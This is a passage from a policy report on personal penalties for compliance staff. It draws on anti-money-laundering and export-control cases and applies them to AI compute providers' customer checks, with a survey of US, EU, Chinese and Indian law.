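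The court fined Bekier A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, banned them for six and seven years respectively, and ordered them to pay 45% of ASIC's costs (Clayton Utz, *ASIC v Bekier*). ASIC will not appeal the ruling in the directors' favour (Business News Australia, *Former Star Entertainment CEO Matt Bekier hit with six-year ban*). Martin has appealed (Neilson 2026, *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties*), so the outcome may change.

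All four executives broke the general duty of care and diligence that officers owe their company, so Australia needed no special rule about AML staff to hold them liable. The companies that run the casinos faced their own AML case, and in October 2026 the Federal Court was reluctant to set their penalty above A$260 million. The court took into account what Star had already paid and the suspension of its casino licences, Neilson reported in *Star penalty marks first contested AML/CTF issue*.

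### Opioid orders in Rochester

The closest parallel to selling chips is outside finance, in drug wholesaling. American drug wholesalers must run a system to spot suspicious orders for controlled drugs and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The rule defines suspicious orders as those that are of unusual size or frequency or that depart substantially from a normal pattern. A wholesaler can see what a pharmacy orders but cannot follow the pills to the patients, much as a compute provider can see how many chips a reseller buys but may not know who uses them.

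Rochester Drug Cooperative, a wholesaler in New York State, filled more than 1.5 million orders for controlled drugs between 2012 and 2016. It reported four as suspicious, but prosecutors found at least 2,000 more that it should have reported. Its oxycodone sales rose from 4.7 million tablets a year to 42.2 million, while the pay of its chief executive, Laurence Doud, more than doubled. Compliance staff had identified pharmacies that filled prescriptions for doctors under investigation or took an unusual share of payments in cash, but the company kept supplying them.

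In April 2019 Manhattan prosecutors charged Doud and the former head of compliance, William Pietruszewski, with conspiring to distribute drugs, a charge they normally bring against traffickers. Pietruszewski pleaded guilty and cooperated. A jury convicted Doud in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. The company agreed to pay $20 million in 2019 and went bankrupt in 2020.

Prosecutors had to prove that Doud knowingly joined a conspiracy, and they could because many employees had told him about the pharmacies. His pay had risen with sales, which made his motive easy to explain to a jury. A prosecutor might prove the same of an executive who kept supplying resellers that staff had repeatedly identified as fronts. Convicting someone over a single suspicious order would be far harder.

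### Rare cases and small fines

The table compares the most senior person punished in each case with the firm.

| Person and firm | Fault | Personal penalty | Firm's penalty | Personal fine as a share of the firm's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haider, MoneyGram | Recklessness alleged; no admission of wilfulness | $250,000; three-year bar | $100 million | 0.25% |
| LaFontaine, U.S. Bank | Recklessness | $450,000 | $613 million | 0.07% |
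| Daly, Canaccord | Failure to take reasonable steps | $10,000; 12-month suspension | $80 million | 0.01% |
| Zhao, Binance | Criminal wilfulness | $50 million; four months in prison, later pardoned | $4.3 billion | 1.2% |
| Bekier, Star | Lack of care and diligence | A$700,000; six-year ban | Up to A$260 million | At least 0.27% |
| Doud, Rochester | Knowing conspiracy | 27 months in prison | $20 million | – |

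The shares are tiny partly because a firm's penalty covers the conduct of many people over many years. A small share can still be most of an employee's savings, and a suspension may cost much more than the fine. The penalties also fell unevenly on the people punished. Zhao's $50 million was a small fraction of a fortune of tens of billions of dollars, while Daly's $10,000 fine came with a year away from the job.

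Few people face such penalties. Before Haider, FinCEN had last gone to court to enforce a civil penalty in 1994. In 2020 Morrison Foerster believed that LaFontaine was only the second person FinCEN had fined for failings in an AML programme they oversaw, and FinCEN has fined few others since. FINRA has been more active, though its fines are smaller. It settled with the former AML officers of Brown Brothers Harriman and Raymond James for $25,000 each, while the firms paid $8 million and $17 million. FX News Group's *FINRA fines, suspends former Interactive Brokers AML Compliance Officer* describes another case, in which the firm's written procedures had given the officer "full responsibility" for the programme.

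The United States has about 3,300 brokers, according to Caballero and colleagues, and each must have an AML officer. If regulators punished five of these officers a year, the average officer's risk would be about 0.15% a year. Most officers run decent programmes, so the risk is higher for those who do not. If one broker in twenty has serious failings, and regulators punish officers only at those brokers, the risk for those officers is about 3% a year, or 14% over five years. These estimates are rough, because the five cases and the one in twenty are guesses.

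If a punished officer loses $210,000 (a $10,000 fine plus a year's pay), the expected loss for an officer in a badly run firm is about $6,400 a year. An officer who expects to be fired for demanding ten more investigators might rationally keep quiet. The earlier account manager example used a 10% chance of punishment even in its row for weak enforcement.

### Did the punishments deter anyone?

LaFontaine left U.S. Bank in 2014, the year FinCEN fined Haider, so he could not have learned much from the case. Canaccord's staff could have learned from both cases, because the failures that FinCEN penalised there began in March 2018, ten months after Haider settled, and lasted until June 2024, more than four years after LaFontaine's penalty. Daly and Lorenzo worked in the same field as Haider and LaFontaine, but the earlier penalties had no visible effect on the backlog of unread reports.

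This is poor evidence that personal penalties fail. An officer who read about Haider and then closed a fraudulent outlet would not appear in any enforcement record, and there is no comparison group of similar firms whose officers did not face the threat. The evidence from bankers' marriages and Indian directors is better because the law changed for only some people.

The delays probably weakened the threat of punishment. Haider settled nine years after leaving MoneyGram, and LaFontaine paid six years after leaving the bank. FINRA first criticised Canaccord's monitoring in 2013, twelve years before it sanctioned Daly. Few people take a penalty that far off as seriously as they should, and many will have changed jobs or retired before it arrives.

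Fining only the firm can also fail. In December 2018 UBS Financial Services paid $14.5 million, partly because it had not properly monitored wire transfers in foreign currencies. It promised to fix the problem but then failed to monitor more than 50,000 further transfers, worth over $10 billion, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. In August 2026 FinCEN fined it $125 million, the largest AML penalty on any broker. The first fine equaled about 0.14 percent of the value of those further transfers, so it could easily have looked like a business cost, as supporters of personal liability would predict. But penalizing a compliance officer in 2018 might have changed just as little if the firm had hired a replacement with the same budget.

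### How much criminal money the rules catch

Customer checks are worth copying only if they work, and in finance this is disputed. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder through the financial system in 2009, and that authorities seized well under 1% of it, probably about 0.2%, or roughly $3 billion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU authorities temporarily froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds and permanently confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the policy recovers.

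These figures measure different things. Each compares a fairly solid number, the money seized, with a guess at how much criminals earn, and Europol's confiscations include some that did not result from a bank's report. AML rules also have purposes that seizures don't measure. A report may help the police convict someone without recovering any money, and a launderer who cannot open an ordinary account has to pay more to move cash. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the data were too poor to tell whether the system works. Pol's cost comparison is therefore less certain than it looks, but nobody has produced good evidence that banks stop a large share of dirty money.

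A low interception rate would matter less for compute providers if the project were large. A launderer who loses 2% of the money can carry on with the other 98%, but a developer who loses 10,000 chips halfway through a training run has a more serious problem. Misuse may need eight chips for a day, so a system that catches 2% of bad customers would do almost nothing to prevent it.

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed new US AML rules on customer due diligence, following Executive Order 14406. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many American banks, presented the change as a way to strengthen checks on the greatest threats while "reducing unnecessary regulatory burden". Its chairman, Travis Hill, welcomed "greater flexibility" for banks. The public has 60 days from publication to comment, so the final rules could change.

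Looser rules on method could make an officer's position worse. An officer can prove that they completed ten required steps, but one told to concentrate on the biggest risks has to choose, and a regulator will judge that choice after learning which customer turned out to be a criminal. FinCEN made its proposal in a year when it twice broke its record for a penalty on a broker, so firms are getting more discretion while the penalties for using it badly rise.

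### What carries over to compute providers

At MoneyGram, the conflict between sales and compliance stopped a policy that would have closed fraudulent outlets, and at Rochester it was built into the chief executive's pay. Compute providers would face almost the same conflict over orders worth millions, and it would probably be worse because a single customer can fill a large part of a smaller provider's data centre.

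A record that staff cannot change would also be useful at compute providers. Canaccord's log showed who had opened which report and for how many seconds. A compute provider could log each customer check and monitoring alert in the same way, so that a regulator could tell an officer who made a reasonable mistake from one who never looked. The same fault standard could also apply. An officer who ignored a list of suspicious resellers would be reckless under FinCEN's definition, but one who believed a well-forged identity would not.

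Other parts of the anti-money-laundering (AML) approach would not transfer to compute providers. A bank sees the sender, recipient and amount of every payment, and there are enough suspicious payments for an officer to find a pattern. MoneyGram also had thousands of complaints from victims. A compute provider sees the size and shape of the work but not its purpose, receives few large training orders, and gets no complaints from victims while a model is being trained. Its officer might be judged on a single case, while AML officers usually get into trouble for neglecting hundreds.

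American banks also send their reports to an agency that has received them for decades and has published guidance on warning signs. No such agency exists for compute, so an officer who wanted to report the reseller would not know where to send the report or what to put in it. Haider's lawyers could argue about the wording of a statute that Congress passed in 1970, but the first compute officer to face a penalty would be arguing about a new law, and about what counts as a reasonable check when no court or inspector has described one.

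Inspections could fill part of that gap fairly quickly. Each of the American AML officers was warned before being penalised: Haider by the fraud department, LaFontaine by colleagues and the bank's regulator, and Daly by three rounds of criticism from FINRA. A regulator of compute providers could require such a warning before punishing anyone for a badly run programme. The first inspection would produce a written list of defects, and only an officer who did nothing about them would risk a fine or a ban. Someone who lied to the inspector or knowingly helped the hidden user could still be punished without a warning.

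## What US law can already do to people at compute providers

The United States has no general law that requires compute providers to check their customers, but it controls who may receive advanced AI chips. Anyone who deliberately breaks those controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. Export law is therefore the strongest means American authorities have to punish someone at a compute provider. But its purpose is to keep technology from hostile countries, so whether it covers the reseller order depends largely on where the hidden user is based.

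### Chips abroad, customers in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

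The bureau narrowed this exception with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, before the bureau had considered public comments. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. The rule applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

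Officials will decide licence applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives weapons development and cyber-espionage as examples of what remote access to advanced chips could support. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it considered them less of a threat.

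A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. The reseller's 10,000 chips would total about 13 times the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than three years for a training run on the scale of GPT-4, so the rule covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim wanted to check.

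The rule also covers what happens after the chips are sold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that bought chips for a permitted purpose needs a licence before it gives a Chinese company access above the threshold. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Chips at several sites count together if the sites share resources and balance work between them.

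Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports. The bureau also took positions, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, on whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. An employee who approved one in 2025 could point to the bureau's opinions from 2009 and 2014, which would make it hard to prove that the employee broke the law deliberately.

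Exporters now also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction.

A provider that keeps its chips in the United States has not exported them. Under this rule, it can apparently still rent them to a Chinese company without a licence, because the rule targets data centres in other countries, as the bureau stressed when announcing it.

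### What an employee must know

In export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. If the account manager noticed that the reseller's staff kept mentioning a parent company in Shanghai and decided not to ask about it, that could count as knowledge, even if nobody at the provider saw the parent company's name on a document.

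Carelessness alone is not enough to show knowledge. The bureau also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any ownership by people in the listed countries. But it treats this as part of complying with the licence requirement, so skipping the check may matter mainly as evidence of knowledge. A compliance officer who never asked who owned the reseller would struggle to claim ignorance, while one who asked, checked the answers and was deceived by a well-forged identity would not have had knowledge.

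Under the new data-centre rule, whether a person needs a licence depends on what they knew, which is unusual in export law. If a shipment needs a licence simply because of its destination, the bureau can impose a civil fine without proving that the exporter knew about the requirement.

### Fines, prison and export bans

Export law applies to any person, so an employee could not easily use the argument Thomas Haider of MoneyGram tried, that the duty belonged only to the institution. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully violates export controls faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. The same penalties apply to attempts, conspiracies, and aiding and abetting. Prosecutors generally must show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, but not that the defendant knew which regulation it broke.

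The government can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness. Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) lists the maximum per violation as the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. The government generally adjusts the maximum for inflation each year, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. The Commerce Department can also revoke a person's licence or ban them from exporting.

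The maximum civil fine on a $40 million transaction would be $80 million. Few regulators would demand that much from an employee, but in the earlier calculation a loss of just over $1.2 million was enough to deter the account manager. That calculation assumed a $60,000 commission, a 50% chance that the customer was bad and a 10% chance of punishment if so ($60,000 ÷ 0.05). The maximum penalties are therefore high enough, and their effect depends mainly on whether employees think anyone will find out.

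The statute also covers conduct after a sale. It forbids using, storing, selling or servicing an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred, which could apply to a data-centre manager who keeps smuggled chips running. People who have made statements to the Commerce Department must also correct them if they receive information that would show "a reasonably prudent person" that the facts have changed. An executive who had told the department that the reseller served only Thai hospitals could break this rule by carelessly ignoring evidence that it had other customers.

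### Americans who help from abroad

Separate limits apply to "US persons", including American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they work. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* that using advanced chips to train AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other listed countries.

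As a result, US persons may need a licence to provide support that they know will or may help train AI models for companies based in those countries. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment", according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* ties the requirement to knowing that the support may serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose, so most work on Chinese AI models probably falls outside it. But an American engineer at a foreign-owned data centre in Singapore could be personally liable for helping a Chinese military laboratory train a model, even if the chips had been there for years.

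### The Super Micro case

The most prominent prosecution over AI chips concerns people who sold servers, but it's the best available guide to how prosecutors might treat staff at a compute provider. Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers containing Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded it in 1993 and was a director and senior vice president for business development.

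In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China without licences. The others were Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer". The indictment covers about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance team about who would use them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The main charge, conspiring to violate export law, carries up to 20 years in prison. All three were also charged with conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

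Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because a grand jury subpoenaed the company and Liaw's lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court.

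Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the original charges (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sun made the plea under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The plea does not prove anything against Liaw. If Sun has agreed to testify, though, the case would show why Mullin and Snyder saw value in letting prosecutors offer lighter penalties in exchange for evidence.

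Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the company appeared to be a victim. Its independent directors then hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate. In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigation had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. The company said its compliance staff had acted in good faith. It also disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct, and dismissed some of them.

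The finding about senior managers covers only current ones, so it leaves out Liaw, who held a senior post until prosecutors made the charges public. The company also gave few details of what the investigators found, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). An earlier internal inquiry in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls, though court records suggest that the alleged scheme was under way at the time.

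The 2024 inquiry also recommended replacing the chief financial officer immediately, but the officer was still in the job 20 months later. Outside investigations continue. The Securities and Exchange Commission has subpoenaed the company, and in July 2026 the Taiwanese authorities detained four of its employees for questioning.

Prosecutors have not charged any of Supermicro's compliance officers. In the anti-money-laundering cases, by contrast, regulators punished compliance officers for not acting on problems they knew about or should have noticed. At a compute provider, export prosecutors would probably start with the account manager and anyone senior who helped conceal the real user. A compliance officer whom those employees had deceived would more likely be a witness.

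### Three failed attempts to require customer checks

Export controls give a provider little reason to ask an American customer what it is training. Since 2024, federal and state lawmakers and officials have made three notable attempts to require customer checks directly, but none of those requirements is in force.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules for American cloud companies with foreign customers. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, each provider would need a written programme for verifying who its foreign customers were and who owned them, and would have to certify it every year. The provider would also have to make its foreign resellers run such programmes and close the account of any that did not. This requirement would have helped in the reseller order only if the reseller were foreign.

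Anyone who failed to comply could have faced civil penalties, criminal fines or up to 20 years in prison. The prison term came from the emergency-powers statute behind the proposal, which reserves it for wilful violations. A compliance officer might therefore have gone to prison for knowingly certifying a programme that existed only on paper, but not for missing a forged passport. Since most of the duties fell on the provider, an employee might have repeated Haider's argument.

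The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that called for the reports on AI training it would have required. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order from Trump's first term, so the department might be able to revive them without new authority.

In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced S.5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee the most powerful AI models and help prevent biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Companies that sold or rented very large amounts of computing power would have had to vet their customers and report to the office. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

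California's SB 1047 came closest to becoming law. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Besides imposing duties on AI developers, it covered anyone operating a "computing cluster". Before a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

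These duties carried only civil penalties, of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for a related series of violations. They applied to whoever operated the cluster, so the company would normally have paid.

SB 1047 would not have covered the reseller's order either. The bill applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 of the reseller's chips, more than a mid-sized provider is likely to have linked together. A covered model also had to use more than 10^26 operations in training, and the reseller's order allowed at most 8 × 10^25. California replaced the vetoed bill in 2025 with SB 53, which regulates developers and does not require compute providers to check their customers.

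### When selling a service helps a crime

If providers have no specific duty to check customers, prosecutors or victims would have to argue that the provider helped its customer commit a crime. Federal law punishes people who aid and abet a crime, but only if they meant to help it succeed. Knowing that some customers are probably criminals is not enough.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat businesses that had sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as part of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold morphine by mail to a small-town doctor in quantities far beyond what a doctor could need. The Court thought that a seller of restricted goods has more reason to notice a suspicious order than a seller of sugar.

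Computing power has been more like sugar than a restricted product, since most customers use it lawfully and nobody has needed a licence to rent it. The November 2026 rule restricts large amounts of it for some customers, which could make it easier to persuade a jury that an account manager understood what an odd order meant.

Victims who sue face a similar obstacle. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had aided the group by knowingly letting it use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. It found that the companies' relationship with the group was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" and that they had no general duty to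 remove users who might do harm.

The Court left open that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods. A compute provider is less passive than a social media platform. It may negotiate for weeks with a customer that wants 10,000 chips, link the chips to suit that customer and send engineers to fix faults during the run. But if a reseller deceived everyone at the provider, the provider's staff still did not consciously take part in any wrongdoing.

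*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* made claims against service providers even harder to win. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, well over 100,000 notices about customers who were illegally sharing music, and Cox had kept most of those customers. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve customers after warnings about them is not enough to prove intent.

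*Cox* suggests that courts will be reluctant to create a duty to disconnect customers without legislation, but it is a copyright case and does not decide criminal or negligence cases. Congress could still create that duty and make violations punishable by prison, as it has for export violations.

### The reseller order under today's law

The table shows how current federal law would probably treat the main failures in the reseller order. The middle column applies if the chips are in an overseas data centre and the provider has no licence.

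| Failure | Hidden user based in China | Hidden user based in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Account manager knew who the user was and concealed it | Crime, with up to 20 years in prison | Crime only if the manager meant to help the user commit an offence |
| Account manager suspected the truth and avoided asking | Civil penalty; prison if prosecutors can prove wilfulness | Probably no penalty |
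| Compliance officer carelessly missed warning signs | Probably no penalty | No penalty |
| Compliance officer did a full check and accepted a well-forged identity | No penalty | No penalty |
| Chief executive set high sales targets and never heard of the reseller | No penalty | No penalty |
| Any employee knowingly lied to federal investigators about a material fact | Crime | Crime |

If the chips were in the United States, the November 2026 rule apparently would not apply, so most of the middle column would look more like the right-hand one. An exception is a hidden user on a US sanctions list. Serving that user could be illegal wherever the chips were, with similar maximum penalties.

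The largest gap involves an American developer who hides their identity while training a dangerous model, one of the main cases for which Egan and Heim designed their checks. An account manager who knew the developer's identity could say nothing and keep the commission without breaking any federal customer-check rule. The rules also don't cover most misuse. An attacker who rents eight chips for a day is far below the threshold of about 750, even if the attacker is a Chinese company.

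Shareholders could try to hold executives personally liable. In 2023 a Delaware court held that a company's officers, like its directors, must act on serious warning signs in the areas they manage. This ruling might apply to a chief executive who repeatedly ignored reports that resellers were hiding their users. But shareholders would have to prove bad faith, and any damages would go to the company.

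## Personal penalties for cloud and hosting staff in other countries

The European Union, China and India regulate cloud companies directly, and all three let the authorities punish the people who run them. China and India also require the companies to identify their customers. The United States has tried three times to impose such a requirement and failed. But there is little public evidence that officials have used these powers against cloud staff. The people who have gone to prison worked for hosting companies that had set out to serve criminals.

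### Europe: a ban that ends when the company complies

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers cloud and data-centre companies as well as sectors such as energy and transport. Each member state's law must require a company's top managers to approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. It must also allow managers to be held liable for breaches of the rules.

The harshest personal measure is a temporary ban on managing the company. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out the order of events.

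1. The regulator orders the company to correct a security failing.
2. If the order has no effect, the regulator sets a deadline.
3. If the company misses the deadline, the regulator can ask a court or other competent body to bar its chief executive or legal representative from managing it.
4. The ban ends as soon as the company does what the regulator asked.

This puts pressure on a manager but does not punish past conduct. A chief executive who obeys the first order cannot receive the ban, however badly the company behaved before. The American anti-money-laundering officers also received warnings before their penalties, but no statute required those warnings.

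The ban applies only to companies that the directive classes as "essential". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the rule on managers' liability also covers the less critical "important" companies. A cloud company generally becomes essential when it outgrows the EU's definition of a medium-sized business, which it can do with fewer than 250 staff if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its assets exceed €43 million. The provider in the reseller order owns at least 10,000 expensive chips, so it would probably qualify.

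The bigger limit is that NIS2 doesn't require cloud companies to check their customers. Its security duties concern the company's own systems and services. The directive does require companies that register internet domain names to verify their customers' identities. If the reseller hid its user from a provider in Frankfurt, nobody there would have broken NIS2 unless the provider had also neglected its own security.

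Most governments missed the October 2024 deadline to pass their national laws. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. No ban on the head of a cloud company has become widely known, which is unsurprising because the laws are so new.

### China: fines smaller than the commission

China has fined individual staff under its Cybersecurity Law since 2017. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Companies that provide certain network services must refuse service to anyone who will not give their true identity. If a company ignores an order to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators fine it between RMB 50,000 and RMB 500,000. They also fine the managers and other staff "directly responsible" between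 RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000 (about $1,500 to $15,000), according to the English translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

The 2025 amendments added app closure to the penalties for breaking the identity rule, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. They also raised the top personal fine for neglecting network security to RMB 1 million (about $147,000), which applies only to disasters such as a critical system losing its main functions.

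The identity rule lists network access, domain names, telephone lines, publishing and messaging, but does not mention cloud computing. In 2017 the telecoms regulator in Guangdong province nevertheless applied it to Alibaba Cloud, ordering the company to correct failures in registering its users' real identities. The regulator announced no fines on employees.

China's 2022 law against telephone and online fraud (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法*) explicitly bars companies from providing server hosting or cloud services to unidentified customers. In serious cases, regulators can fine the responsible staff up to RMB 200,000 (about $29,000), whether or not the customer turned out to be a fraudster.

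A $29,000 fine, even if it were certain to be imposed, would not outweigh the account manager's $60,000 commission on the reseller order. It might still worry the compliance officer, who earns nothing from the sale.

China punishes knowing help more severely. Anyone who gives technical support to a person they know is endangering cybersecurity, for example by breaking into networks, faces up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to RMB 1 million, even if the conduct is not a crime. They also cannot work in cybersecurity management or key network jobs for five years, or for life after a criminal penalty. The ban would probably harm a young engineer far more than the fine. The rule fits an employee who knowingly rents servers to hackers much better than one who rents chips to a secretive AI developer.

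In January 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law. *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (NPC Observer, 2026) would forbid anyone to supply cloud services or rented computing power to people they know are using networks to break the law, with up to 15 days' detention in serious cases. It would also make the head of each network company primarily responsible for preventing cybercrime, and would require cloud companies to detect and block malicious code and networks of hijacked computers. In serious cases, responsible staff at companies that neglected these duties could be fined up to RMB 200,000. AI companies would have to watch for users who mass-produce malicious code and report them to the police.

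The clearest examples of China penalising compliance staff come from the payments industry. In February 2021 the central bank's Chongqing office fined a payment company RMB 8.68 million for failings that included not identifying customers and opening anonymous or false-name accounts. It also fined the chief compliance officer RMB 130,000 and a deputy general manager RMB 50,000, according to the People's Bank of China's *行政处罚信息公示表* (2021), a public table of penalties. The compliance officer's fine was only about $20,000, but at 1.5% of the company's fine, it was a much larger share than in the American cases.

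### India: customer records and a year in prison

India came closest to the checks that Egan and Heim proposed. In April 2022 the government's cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), issued *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*. The order covers data centres, cloud companies, firms that rent out virtual servers (shares of a physical machine), and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN provider passes customers' internet traffic through its own servers, so websites receive the provider's address instead of the customer's.

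These companies must record a customer's verified name, address and telephone number, its internet addresses and its ownership. They must also ask why the customer wants the service, a requirement that The Leaflet, an Indian legal news site, considered a privacy risk. They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order would require a provider to ask the reseller about its ownership and purpose, but not about the people it sublet the chips to.

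Anyone who fails to comply faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 in 2022) or both, according to TaxGuru's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, which reproduces the agency's guidance. India's Parliament raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees in 2023. If a company breaks the rules, another section of the same act makes the people in charge of its business guilty too, unless they prove that they did not know of the breach or took all due care to prevent it. Britain dropped a similar burden of proof for senior bankers.

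*Comments on New CERT-In Direction*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, argued that the agency had exceeded its legal powers. The government gave small firms, and every company that had to verify customers' details, until 25 September 2022 to comply (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *CERT-In extends timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions*, 2022).

### Who left India

Several VPN companies had promised not to keep customer records, so the order would have made their main selling point illegal. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan noted early reports that Nord, ProtonVPN and Windscribe were considering moving their servers. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said in May 2022 that companies unwilling to follow the rules would have to leave.

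ExpressVPN announced in early June that it was removing its Indian servers. Surfshark and NordVPN did the same that month, and Proton VPN followed in September, shortly before the extended deadline. ExpressVPN still offered customers Indian internet addresses, but through machines in Singapore and Britain, beyond the reach of Indian police.

CERT-In maintained that companies serving Indian users had to comply wherever their servers were. It would have struggled to arrest anyone, since ExpressVPN was based in the British Virgin Islands and NordVPN in Panama. The government later turned to app stores instead, and around the end of 2024 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after it demanded this. No prosecution of a cloud or VPN employee under the 2022 order is widely known.

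The departures from India are poor evidence about personal liability, although they are often cited as a warning about over-deterrence. The prison term had been in the act since 2009, long before any company left. The duty to keep records was new, and a company that sells anonymity would probably have refused it even if the only penalty had been a corporate fine. To isolate the effect of the prison term, India would have had to impose the same duty on some companies without that penalty.

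Unlike the VPN firms, large cloud companies announced major new investments in India. Amazon Web Services said in May 2023 that it would invest $12.7 billion there by 2030, and in October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI data-centre project in the country. These companies already knew their business customers' names and billing details, so the order was much less of a burden for them. This suggests that compute providers would not abandon a large market because of a customer check backed by a prison term, at least if the authorities seldom enforced it. Small AI cloud companies might behave more like the VPN firms if their customers valued secrecy, and they could serve those customers from abroad.

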